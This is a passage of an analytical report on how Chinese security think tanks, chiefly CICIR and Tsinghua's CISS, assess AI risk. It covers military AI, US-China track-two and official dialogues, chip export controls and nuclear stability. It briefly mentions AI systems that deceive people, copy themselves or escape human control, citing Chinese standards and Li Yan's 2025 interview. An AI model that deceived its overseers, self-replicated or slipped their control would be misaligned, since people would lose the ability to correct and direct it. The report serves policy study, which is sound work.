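# How China's national security think tanks view AI risk and what they recommend

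## China's security institutes and their place in policymaking

The Chinese government takes advice on foreign affairs and security from a group of research institutes, several of which now write regularly about artificial intelligence (AI). These advisers fear that people will lose control of advanced AI systems and that the damage will spread through several fields at once, from nuclear weapons to finance. They also fear that China and the United States, each racing for the lead, will misread an accident or an ambiguous move and end up in a confrontation. Another concern is what terrorists and criminal gangs could do with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

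The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security (MSS), warned about losing control of AI in a May 2026 essay, summarised in the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), warns that one side may mistake the other's system failure for hostile intent. Three months earlier, CISS experts Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had devoted a report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, to how terrorist organisations and transnational crime groups could abuse frontier models. The influence of such texts depends on who writes them and how close the writers are to the officials who make decisions.

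### CICIR and its ministry

CICIR gives 1980 as its founding year, after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a directive calling for new institutions for international studies. Its roots go back further. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, called it China's oldest think tank on international relations, the only one that kept working through the Cultural Revolution, and essentially a "Soviet-style intelligence organ". The Open Source Center, a US government unit, included his judgment and much other outside reporting on CICIR in its *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), which it compiled from Chinese and foreign media.

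The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry. Chinese media rarely mention CICIR's affiliation with it, but a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. It is less clear what the affiliation means in practice. *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong monthly hostile to Beijing, claimed that CICIR was the ministry's Eighth Bureau. A rival monthly, *Chien Shao*, replied that CICIR had been the eighth bureau of a Party body, the Central Investigation Department, and that its status changed when that department merged into the new ministry in 1983. According to Shambaugh, the ministry provides most of CICIR's funding, but the institute answers to the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the Party's top foreign policy body, which is also its main customer.

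The Open Source Center itself warned that *Cheng Ming* tends to sensationalise, so the bureau numbers deserve little weight. There was also little visible movement of people between CICIR and the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Geng Huichang, who ran CICIR from 1990 to 1993, became minister of state security in 2007, but the Center found no other senior ministry official who had worked at the institute. More recent sources still describe CICIR as affiliated with the MSS. CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits CICIR with significant influence on how state and Party leaders think about foreign policy, the institute's traditional subject. The claim does not cover AI. China Leadership Monitor mentions the institute in an account of how Xi Jinping has built up the MSS to lead his drive for "comprehensive state security".

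In 2011 CICIR had 380 staff, including 150 research fellows or associate fellows, and they mainly studied the United States. The United States was the topic of 53 percent of the articles on foreign matters that CICIR's Chinese-language journal published between June 2009 and December 2010. CICIR therefore approaches AI from a background of studying a rival power, and its writing on the technology probably reflects that.

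The directors of two CICIR units write on AI. Li Yan heads the Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies and was credited as its director on an article that China-US Focus, an English-language commentary website, published in December 2025. Liu Chong heads the Centre for Sci-Tech and Strategic Studies. Neither unit was among the eleven institutes, eight centres and two divisions that CICIR listed in 2011. The closest matches on that list were an Institute of Information and Social Development Studies and an Institute of Security and Arms Control Studies, so CICIR has since either founded both units or renamed older ones.

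### The other institutes, by sponsor

Only CICIR and the armed forces' institutes, such as the Academy of Military Sciences, are security bodies in the strict sense. A ranking from a 2006 forum of Chinese think tanks placed the Academy fourth and CICIR sixth in the country for influence. It was reportedly based on how many consultations and reports each had provided to the government and how much effect its advice had. This report includes the other institutes for comparison.

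| Institute | Sponsor | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Ministry of State Security | Security body |
| Academy of Military Sciences | People's Liberation Army | Security body |
| CISS | Tsinghua University | Comparison |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Shanghai city government | Comparison |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council | Comparison |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | Fudan University | Comparison |
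| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Comparison |

CISS is sponsored by a university but has good official connections. Its founding chair, Fu, is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the author's note in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the American and British AI safety institutes, leaves it off the main list because AI is only one of several subjects CISS studies. According to the survey, CISS shares many staff with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

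The institutes often share staff. Lu was lead author on *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a Shanghai report on international AI rules, while also a specially appointed expert at CISS, and he opened the CISS report on misuse in 2026. Agreement between the Shanghai and Tsinghua institutes may therefore reflect one person's views.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's AI centre, is also a professor of American studies. In an interview that the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance republished, she has argued that three successive US administrations differed in emphasis but shared the premise that China is America's chief strategic competitor in AI. CAICT, by contrast, tests models for industry. It checks for outputs in which a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-human inclinations", which may be a sign of worry about loss of control, according to the survey.

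### How advice reaches the government

According to the Open Source Center's record of its website, CICIR submits its research to "relevant government departments" and carries out projects that the government commissions. The site described only one commissioned project, on national crisis management. Even less is public about its internal reports, though *Cheng Ming* claimed in the 1990s that CICIR compiled two restricted bulletins for officials, one every ten days on major world events and other countries' China policies, and the other every three or four days with excerpts from foreign speeches, documents and editorials.

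Internal papers occasionally become public. In May 2020, the *South China Morning Post* reported on a CICIR paper warning that a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could tip relations with the United States into confrontation (Lee 2020, *China's think tanks*). But outsiders mostly have to rely on CICIR's publications to infer what it tells its ministry about AI.

*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes similar routes for AI policy in general. Ministries commission research reports (课题, *keti*) from institutes and universities, often to get comments on a draft. Experts can also send recommendations directly, hoping that a senior official will add a *pishi* (批示), a written instruction for the bureaucracy to act on them. Outsiders seldom see the reports or the *pishi*.

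Seats on expert committees and drafting groups are easier to trace. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a committee to write an ethical framework for AI research, and its members include scholars from CAICT and Tsinghua's governance institute. CASS scholars produced one of the two expert drafts of a national AI law. However, membership lists do not show who argued for which sentence, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that expert drafts in neighbouring fields have had very different outcomes.

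The same two researchers include CASS, CAICT and CISS in their list of key institutions in Chinese AI policy discussions, but not CICIR. CICIR may have little part in writing domestic AI rules, or it may work through channels the researchers could not observe. Secrecy would fit an institute under an intelligence ministry, but that is a guess. CICIR's absence from the list is a reason to be cautious about assuming that its closeness to the MSS gives it a role in AI regulation.

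Leaders also hear directly from scientists. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018) is the text of a lecture on AI that a professor of computer vision gave to the standing committee of the national legislature. Unlike most briefings, it is publicly available, in both Chinese and English.

Signed commentary is the channel that outsiders can read in full. CICIR's researchers write for the institute's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, and for newspapers and websites, and they also give interviews. In one interview, published by People's Daily Online and reproduced in East View Press' *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, Li Yan dismissed American talk of a "China threat" in AI as a common tactic of certain people in the United States.

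The last channel is track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials of different countries talk without negotiating for their governments. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held fourteen rounds on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has also published three glossaries of AI terms. Only the glossaries and reports are public, not the conversations. Chinese experts can also bring advice home from these meetings. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think that these experts' contact with foreign colleagues, which is more frequent than that of officials, helps explain why Chinese and foreign AI rules resemble each other in places.

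### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them even when the author did not. In the usual English translation, Xi Jinping told an internet conference in 2015 that "security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security". Translating *anquan* as "safety" in both places would be equally accurate. English readers will probably take the "security" version as a remark about the state and its enemies, and the "safety" version as advice to engineers.

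The word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", is also ambiguous in technical documents. In 2024 TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, issued requirements for generative AI services. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, call them "Basic Security Requirements", while the translation cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has "Basic Safety Requirements". Both translations are correct. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, TC260 wanted providers to be wary of models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and also listed content that incites the subversion of state power among the main risks. A CICIR author who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection from a runaway model or from a foreign intelligence service, and sometimes uses the word in both senses in one paragraph.

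Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is narrower. The definition in a CISS glossary covers both an AI system that no longer acts as its rules or operators intend and one that people can no longer direct or stop.

### Three cautions for the reader

*China-US launch AI dialogue* cautions that the expert views it gathers help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy. A signed article by a CICIR director is not government policy either. It presumably stays within what the MSS will tolerate, but even a faithful statement of one ministry's view would not show what the government as a whole will do, because Chinese ministries disagree about AI. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the science and industry ministries as generally inclined towards lighter rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet and of AI services, as inclined towards stricter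 ones.

Public texts are also written for foreign readers. In September 2024 TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document on AI risks and countermeasures, in English. Qiao-Franco and van Beek say this is uncommon for the committee and take it as a sign that it wanted a foreign audience. They argue that China's international AI initiatives, which commit it to little, help it claim the moral high ground against the countries that restrict its access to chips. CISS issues its reports in Chinese and English, and Li Yan's article for China-US Focus appeared in English. A call for cooperation in such texts has a diplomatic use whether or not its author believes it. The same argument is better evidence of what the author thinks when it also appears in Chinese, in a journal that few foreigners read.

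The third caution concerns collections of quotations, where many English-speaking readers encounter Chinese views on AI risk. Wasil and Durgin's survey is a careful example. They started with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, used it to find further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and the senior academics who advise them. They kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. This rule made it almost certain that they would find experts in both countries who acknowledge extreme risks. They call their method subjective and say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. The survey is evidence that some prominent people hold these views, but it does not measure how common the views are.

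It can also give too favorable a picture by relying on an early text. The passage on deception and self-replication comes from the TC260 requirements of early 2024. When the survey came out that June, TC260 had already circulated a first draft of the more authoritative national standard that would follow. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, that draft did not mention long-term risks.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more openly a work of advocacy. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Its three-page memo gathers statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures "demonstrating their desire to coordinate". It quotes nobody who is reluctant and does not explain how it searched for statements. One entry is a July 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United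 Nations asked that humanity keep the ability to press a stop button. The *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, headlined its report on the same debate with his opposition to the use of AI for military hegemony, but MIRI's excerpt omits that objection.

The two collections also overlap. Both quote China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with the United States and other countries that year. Both also quote Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who appears in four of the memo's twelve entries, on a superintelligence that sees humans as humans see ants. Someone who read both could overestimate the amount of evidence, because much of it is the same. MIRI's memo has one entry from CISS, by its deputy director Xiao Qian. The survey has none from any security institute in the table above, and neither collection quotes CICIR.

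## From military stability to national security, 2019 to 2024

China's institutes first studied AI as a weapons issue, asking in 2019 how it would affect arms races, crises and nuclear deterrence. By 2024, CICIR was writing about AI as a source of national power, and its cyber specialist Li Yan was asking how a state builds the capacity to protect its security across the whole field of AI. Between those years, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

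### The CISS-Brookings dialogue

The World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, included a special session on AI. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu, the chair of CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security, Xiao Qian of CISS said in Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019. According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), Fu launched the project with John Allen, a retired senior American officer. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

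Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks on the American side, told the Brookings webinar that he had worried about an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had persuaded many people that AI was improving faster than expected. He feared that if each country saw the other investing and could not ask why, they might end up in a conflict neither wanted. He also thought it made sense to begin with the two countries spending most on AI, because norms against nuclear proliferation had started between two powers and later spread to others.

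The teams continued to hold two rounds a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), and eleven by January 2025. Xiao and Zhu concede that the discussions "progressed haltingly" as trust between the two governments declined. Xiao said in the webinar that each new set of sanctions made it harder to meet.

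The experts first discussed weapons, covering how an AI system identifies a target, whether it can comply with international law, what data it learns from and how secure it is. They then discussed confidence-building measures, the notifications and exchanges rivals use to reassure each other, but made less progress. Xiao and Zhu call this work exploratory and say the military and technological rivalry makes such measures uncertain.

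In the early rounds, each side wrote a memo on how AI systems fail. Meserole told the Brookings audience that if Americans believe the Chinese do not understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and will be tempted to cut corners to keep up. The Chinese will be tempted in the same way if they believe this of the Americans. He thought the memos had weakened this reason to rush. They may well have done so among the participants, though nobody has shown that they changed a decision in either military.

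The teams also played through imaginary crises, partly because there were so few real cases of military AI to discuss. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, began with simple hypotheticals and moved on to games in which Chinese and American players sat on the same team. She made sure the scenarios did not reveal which country had caused the accident. They covered autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle, and some combined AI with nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most, though she did not say what those differences were.

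Lu, the Shanghai scholar who is also attached to CISS, came away from the games thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster, but would also add uncertainty that could make a crisis escalate. Almost every player had insisted on keeping a human in the loop, and he considered international rules urgent. When the moderator asked about cybersecurity, his own field, Lu said that governments had spent years agreeing on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules because nobody could verify compliance. He hoped AI would go better because safety is a more technical subject and no country wants a system it cannot control. His reasoning is plausible for accidents but less convincing for weapons, because governments have the same reasons to hide their work on them as they have in cyberspace.

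The most tangible result is the glossary, which the two teams published in August 2024. Xiao took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which produced a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagree about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. But Brookings describes two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese. The consensus therefore probably means that the teams agreed on which terms mattered and understood how the other side used them. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, similarly described its work on "meaningful human control" as an attempt to find out why the two sides define the phrase differently. That understanding is useful, but the two governments cannot easily limit autonomous weapons while they disagree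 about what autonomy is.

Almost everything known about the dialogue comes from participants, who have reason to think well of it. Xiao judged that the experts had built understanding and trust among themselves, but that geopolitical tension had limited their progress. Members of both delegations, including Sisson, have also written together for the public on military AI, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, so the ideas could reach officials.

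### Three routes for governing military AI

*人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest picture of what CISS researchers were reading in these years. Its lead author, Zhu Rongsheng, also wrote the account of the dialogue with Xiao. The article is about military AI throughout. The journal received it in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released.

The review sorts the literature by what each group of scholars fears. Some expect an arms race in which governments, afraid of falling behind, relax their safety limits and deploy untested weapons. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2019 article by CICIR researcher Li Zheng to support the related idea of a security dilemma, in which the United States sees China's progress in AI as a threat, China speeds up to counter American pressure, and each reads the other's response as proof of hostility. This theme recurs often in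 CICIR's later writing on AI.

Other scholars worry about AI's role in crises. An enemy can poison the data a system learns from, and a clever but surprising recommendation from a machine can make a country's intentions harder to read. The gravest worry is about nuclear weapons. Zhu and colleagues cite the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for the argument that AI could help one country find and track another's nuclear forces. A country that relies on being able to strike back after an attack would then fear losing its weapons and might fire first in a crisis.

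The review also gives the case against alarm. Better surveillance can reassure a government that no attack is coming, and a country that knows its missile silos are easy to find can strengthen them. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new tools. In the United States, a military office could apply for approval of an AI system in two weeks, then spend six months sharing the data needed for approval and up to another year persuading other departments to let the system run on their platforms. Zhu and colleagues admit that neither side has much evidence, since most of the argument comes from security theory.

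They find three routes by which rules might develop.

- Arms control would have the major powers restrain themselves as they did with nuclear and biological weapons. They could sign a treaty, adopt a non-binding code of conduct or agree among themselves to limit one kind of weapon. Some scholars would allow defensive autonomous weapons and set limits on range, ammunition and degree of autonomy.
- A ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, is the aim of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Seven non-governmental organisations founded it in 2012, and it had grown to 151 organisations in 63 countries. Its model is the treaty against landmines.
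- Norms for development would come from engineers and companies. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that none of these routes can dominate in the short term. Their reasons are strongest on the ban. People know what a landmine is, and photographs of landmine victims moved the public. Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon and expect more military value from it than from landmines, and campaigners cannot yet point to a documented humanitarian disaster. The engineers' route is limited because patriotism and money will always lead some engineers to work for the armed forces. Arms control took the United States and the Soviet Union decades. The review is less convincing when it asserts that a complete ban would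 inevitably hold back civilian AI and the digital economy. Much would depend on how the treaty defined the weapons, and the review itself says there is no agreed definition.

The review advises governments to negotiate about realistic situations, such as an AI weapon attacking troops near a dam and flooding the towns downstream. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that China and the United States open an official dialogue on AI, where they could discuss a mutual promise not to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. They think the difficulty is getting each side to believe the other's promise. An American general had already said in 2019 that humans would keep control of nuclear launches, but the review puts little trust in his statement because the US Air Force was putting AI into aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs.

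Some of the review's sources come from inside the Chinese armed forces. It cites a 2019 article on AI and relations with the United States by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, of the military's National University of Defense Technology, for the view that the two countries depend on each other too much to settle the matter by escalating their rivalry. With a third author, they also studied the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones proved so effective that more countries may now buy armed ones. Two articles are not enough to show what the People's Liberation Army thinks. Schneider noted that the American military had published its rules on AI, while in January 2025 she was "still waiting" for comparable public statements from the Chinese side. Her remark was about official policy, which may remain unclear even if military scholars publish a good deal.

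### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led people who did not study weapons to take up the subject of AI. Huang Rihan, a journalism professor at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao Haolong, a master's student at Huaqiao University, wrote one of the more pessimistic Chinese responses for the *Journal of International Security Studies*. Two European specialists on Chinese technology policy, Arcesati and Creemers, summarise the article in *Chinese Assessments of AI*.

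Huang and Yao argued that the United States had come to use its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony. Xi Jinping had described the AI revolution as a chance for China to "overtake on the curve", or pass its rivals while the technology changes, but Huang and Yao thought this would be difficult. They expected generative AI, which produces text and images, to divide the world into haves and have-nots, with a few holding a monopoly. Military use was one of many dangers they listed. Others were that Western countries could use chatbots to manipulate Chinese opinion, that users could feed the chatbots government secrets, that crime would become easier and that many people would lose their jobs.

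Huang and Yao recommended that China build its own coalition by founding regional organisations, sharing training data and technology with other countries, and helping them build infrastructure and train specialists. The proposal responds to American dominance but does not address most of the other dangers they listed, so it is doubtful that it would make anyone safer. Huang and Yao did not work for a security institute, so their article is not evidence of what CICIR thought. But according to Arcesati, pessimism like theirs had become more common in China since the United States began restricting exports of the chips that large AI models depend on. CICIR focused on those restrictions in what it wrote next.

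### CICIR's "intelligence gap"

On 9 January 2024 CICIR published its forecast of the year's global risks, *2024年全球战略与安全风险* (2024). It names no individual authors, which makes it a better guide to the institute's position than a signed article. It lists five risks, among them the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the polarisation of American politics. The risk that concerns AI is that a few countries are deliberately creating an "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) and thereby endangering strategic stability. The argument runs as follows:

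1. Large models have made artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most mental work, a clearer prospect. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects it to go far beyond human level within ten years, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia expects AGI within five.
2. AI that improves itself could let the leader pull further and further ahead, so that latecomers could no longer catch up as they did in the industrial age. CICIR takes this from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.
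3. The United States therefore regards a lead in AI as a key to its hegemony, and it restricts exports of AI chips to keep China behind.
4. Countries that care only about their own security will build separate military AI systems, which are incompatible and which the other side does not understand. Crises between them could escalate faster.
5. AI may change the relative cost of attack and defence and make attacks easier to coordinate. The United States could become able to destroy all of an opponent's offensive forces at one stroke.
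6. The likelier such a strike looks, the more both sides will want to shoot first in a crisis.

The conclusion about shooting first rests on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could always retaliate. This is the best-supported part of the argument, and it is close to the RAND analysis that Zhu and colleagues had reviewed a year earlier, so a Chinese security institute and an American defence think tank share the worry. It does not depend on AGI, since good sensors and fast targeting would be enough. But a successful first strike would be difficult, because the attacker would have to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces at once, and a few surviving missiles could still destroy its cities. CICIR writes only that the United States "may" come to have this ability, and does not consider how the weaker side might hide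 or protect its forces.

CICIR's argument is weakest where it connects the chip restrictions to the crisis. In its heading, CICIR blames the countries that create the gap in strength, but the fourth step is about systems that are closed to each other. Rival armed forces do not share their command systems in any case, so even if Washington lifted every restriction, Chinese and American officers would still not know how each other's military AI works. One could argue that the restrictions make this worse by cutting contact between engineers and dividing the industry into two camps, but CICIR does not make that argument.

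Closing the AI gap between China and the United States would not necessarily restore stability. The gap does add to the fear of a disarming strike, since the weaker side has more to lose from waiting. But if each country could find the other's missiles, both would have a reason to fire early. Chips that help China catch up could also speed up military AI on both sides. Addressing the danger that CICIR describes requires limits on what AI may do to nuclear forces, which equal access to hardware would not provide.

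The account of American motives is also one-sided. CICIR quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, on updating the restrictions at least once a year, but leaves out Washington's stated reason for them, which was to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. Readers need to know that reason to judge whether the policy raises the risk of war, even if they think it is a pretext. CICIR also takes the winner-takes-all logic from an article Schmidt wrote when he was a private citizen.

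Chinese experts also disagreed about AGI. When the moderator of the Brookings webinar remarked that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical than the Americans, Lu said he did not believe the current technical path would lead to AGI. Dong thought many Chinese researchers believed intelligence accumulates through experience, and that start-ups had to earn money quickly from practical products. Xiao described a "very fierce debate" in China, with some scientists convinced that AGI was coming. CICIR had taken its forecasts from two American executives whose companies benefit when people believe those forecasts.

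Seven weeks after CICIR's report, Sun and He (2024) of CISS used the same phrase more gently in *Plugging the intelligence gap*, writing about balanced development and benefits for all countries. CICIR raises this concern too when it asks whether AI will split humanity into two worlds. The double meaning lets China present its dispute with Washington over chips as a concern of every poorer country.

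CICIR recommended dialogue based on common security, leading to shared norms and mechanisms for military AI. At the start of 2024, it publicly worried about who would own the most powerful systems. It expected AGI to free people from boring work and bring great prosperity, provided that no country monopolised it. Unlike in its later writing, CICIR did not discuss whether anyone could control these systems. *2024年全球战略与安全风险* uses the term for loss of control, *shikong*, only twice, once about the world economy and once about terrorism in the Sahel.

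### Li Yan and the capacity for security

Li Yan considered the subject from the perspective of the state that has to act. Her article *人工智能与国家安全* (2024), subtitled "From 'Sense of Security' to 'Securitization'", appeared in a technical journal published by an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Both terms in the subtitle contain *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security.

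In everyday Chinese, a "sense of security" (安全感) is the feeling of being safe. Li uses the term for the problem of understanding how AI and its uses are connected with national security. People have to see that connection before they can say why the technology matters to the state and how it affects the state. Huang and Yao's list, which runs from leaked secrets to manipulated opinion, shows how many issues can fall under national security and how hard they would be to rank by importance.

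For Li, "securitization" (安全化) is the practical problem of how a state protects national security in AI effectively. It means designing and controlling a process that ends in capacity, the ability to act in a particular field. Western scholars of international relations mostly use the word to describe how politicians present an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that the public would otherwise resist, and many of these scholars regard the process with suspicion. Because Li defines the word differently, her version has no built-in warning against going too far. It leads to the question of whether the state is good enough at handling AI as a security matter, rather than the Western question of whether AI should be one at all.

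Li sees the main shortage in research. Practical work had made some progress, and the first AI Safety Governance Framework came out the same year, but scholars had not organized this work or drawn general lessons from it. Officials lacked an analytical framework to guide them. Li tries to supply one by combining national security theory with what is known about governing new technologies. Her project is much less focused on the battlefield than the warning about an intelligence gap. If the aim is general capacity, it covers chatbots that leak data as well as models that guide missiles.

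### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Chinese and American governments began to talk about AI while the institutes were making this shift. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on an official AI dialogue when they met in California in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A few weeks before the Geneva meeting, Xiao and Zhu had predicted that general questions of AI governance would reach the agenda more easily than military ones, because trust was low and an American election was approaching. They seem to have been right. Xu and Sun (2024) report in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and explain their domestic approaches to AI risk, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems.

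The Geneva talks established that officials of both countries could discuss AI risk directly, which until then they had largely left to people like Xiao and Meserole. The talks did not produce common rules, as Chinese commentators who favoured them recognised. Xu and Sun called the talks a crucial step but wanted much more cooperation, and by November Sun and Zhang (2024) were acknowledging scepticism about their results. The talks did not create a lasting channel either. CISS notes that in May 2026 the two heads of state had to agree to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

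When Xi and Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they endorsed the principle that humans should stay in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation to the CISS-Brookings talks, told the Brookings webinar that this had been one of the points of agreement in the dialogue, and he was proud of it. Zhu and colleagues had also proposed the idea in print twenty months before Lima. The experts had therefore helped prepare for the endorsement, but the American military had stated the principle for its own forces as early as 2019, so it is hard to say how much the experts influenced the presidents.

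For the first time, the leaders of both countries had accepted a limit on military AI, if only as a principle. It was still unclear how to verify compliance and what counted as human control. A president who has four minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on is still formally in control. Schneider pointed out in the same webinar that leaders will delegate more once they believe an AI system is intelligent enough, whether or not it is. The principle also leaves out conventional weapons and the AI in aircraft that carry nuclear bombs, which is why Zhu and colleagues had put so little trust in the earlier American promise. Chinese experts later proposed extending the principle.

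It does even less to address the danger that CICIR described in January, because an American system that could find every Chinese missile would frighten Beijing just as much whether a person or a machine gave the order to fire.

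## Loss of control and strategic misjudgment in 2025

In autumn 2025, Li Yan of CICIR gave an interview on technology competition between China and the United States. It was CICIR's clearest statement that year of two dangers from AI, and is summarised in English in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Li said that AI and other cyberspace technologies would bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world". She said people might lose control of advanced systems that teach themselves, and noted that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had compared this risk to pandemics. She also said that great powers might misjudge each other because the technology is so uncertain, and that without effective ways to manage a crisis, this could spiral into a confrontation that neither side could control.

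One reason to single out self-learning systems is that they may come to behave differently after their makers have tested and approved them. Crisis management usually includes measures such as a direct line between officials and a promise to report accidents. China and the United States had few such measures for AI when Li spoke, and their official dialogue on AI had last met in May 2024. Xi told Donald Trump on the sidelines of a summit in South Korea that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the American side did not acknowledge that they had discussed AI.

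CICIR's January 2024 forecast focused on who would own the most powerful systems, not on whether anyone could control them. Less than two years later, Li, one of the institute's directors, named loss of control as a global risk in an interview. Because this was not an institutional forecast, it may reflect Li's own thinking more than a decision by CICIR. It is still the earliest text discussed here in which someone at the institute treats the behaviour of AI systems as a risk alongside the behaviour of the United States.

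### Li's case against the United States

Li sharply criticized the United States, saying its military planning had included cognitive warfare (attempts to shape what people in another country think) since 2015. She said AI models with an ideological slant were now giving these operations more reach and making them harder to notice.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argue in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025) that generative AI produces messages cheaply and quickly, and that these messages can evolve faster than human writers could rework them, leaving lasting pollution in the information people rely on. They expect this to deepen divisions between countries and raise the risk of conflict. But in their account the tools make every kind of international actor better at cognitive warfare, including China. Chinese models also carry official values. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledged in November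 2025 that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. Li's charge is therefore more useful as a warning about the tools than as a description of one country.

She also said that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war" and is repeating what it did to contain the Soviet Union and Japan. *三个角度看清美对华科技竞争“牌局”* (2025), an opinion piece on the *Global Times* website under the name Li Yan, presumably the same author, argues that the tech war began in Trump's first term and will certainly not end with his second, unless a technological leap or a major geopolitical conflict intervenes. It attributes the tech war to a change in American opinion after the financial crisis, when Americans came to blame globalisation for lost factories and trade deficits and saw China's rise eroding American influence. If this is right, a change of president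 will not help much, and China has to plan for lasting pressure. The argument leaves little room for the possibility that China's own actions, such as its industrial policy or military build-up, influenced American opinion.

Li also complained that the United States deregulates at home and practises technology diplomacy with a small bloc of allies while excluding others. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) partly supports her on deregulation. It describes Trump's order of January 2025 to review earlier AI policy and the White House plan of that July, which made more than 90 recommendations for speeding up innovation. But it also lists two state laws that tightened rules that year, a California law on the transparency of frontier models and a New York law that sets red lines for the most advanced ones.

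Some evidence also supports the diplomatic half of the complaint. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This shows that Washington opposed a global regulator, but not that it wanted to shut other countries out.

Li described China's response as technological self-reliance, an open economy, global cooperation and supervision of risks. She ended by calling balancing security and development a shared challenge. Self-reliance is in tension with the rest of her list. Chinese military scholars had seen the mutual dependence of China and the United States as a restraint on escalation, and that restraint will weaken as China becomes more self-reliant. American export controls also weaken it, and Li would probably say they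 left China no choice.

### What it means to lose control

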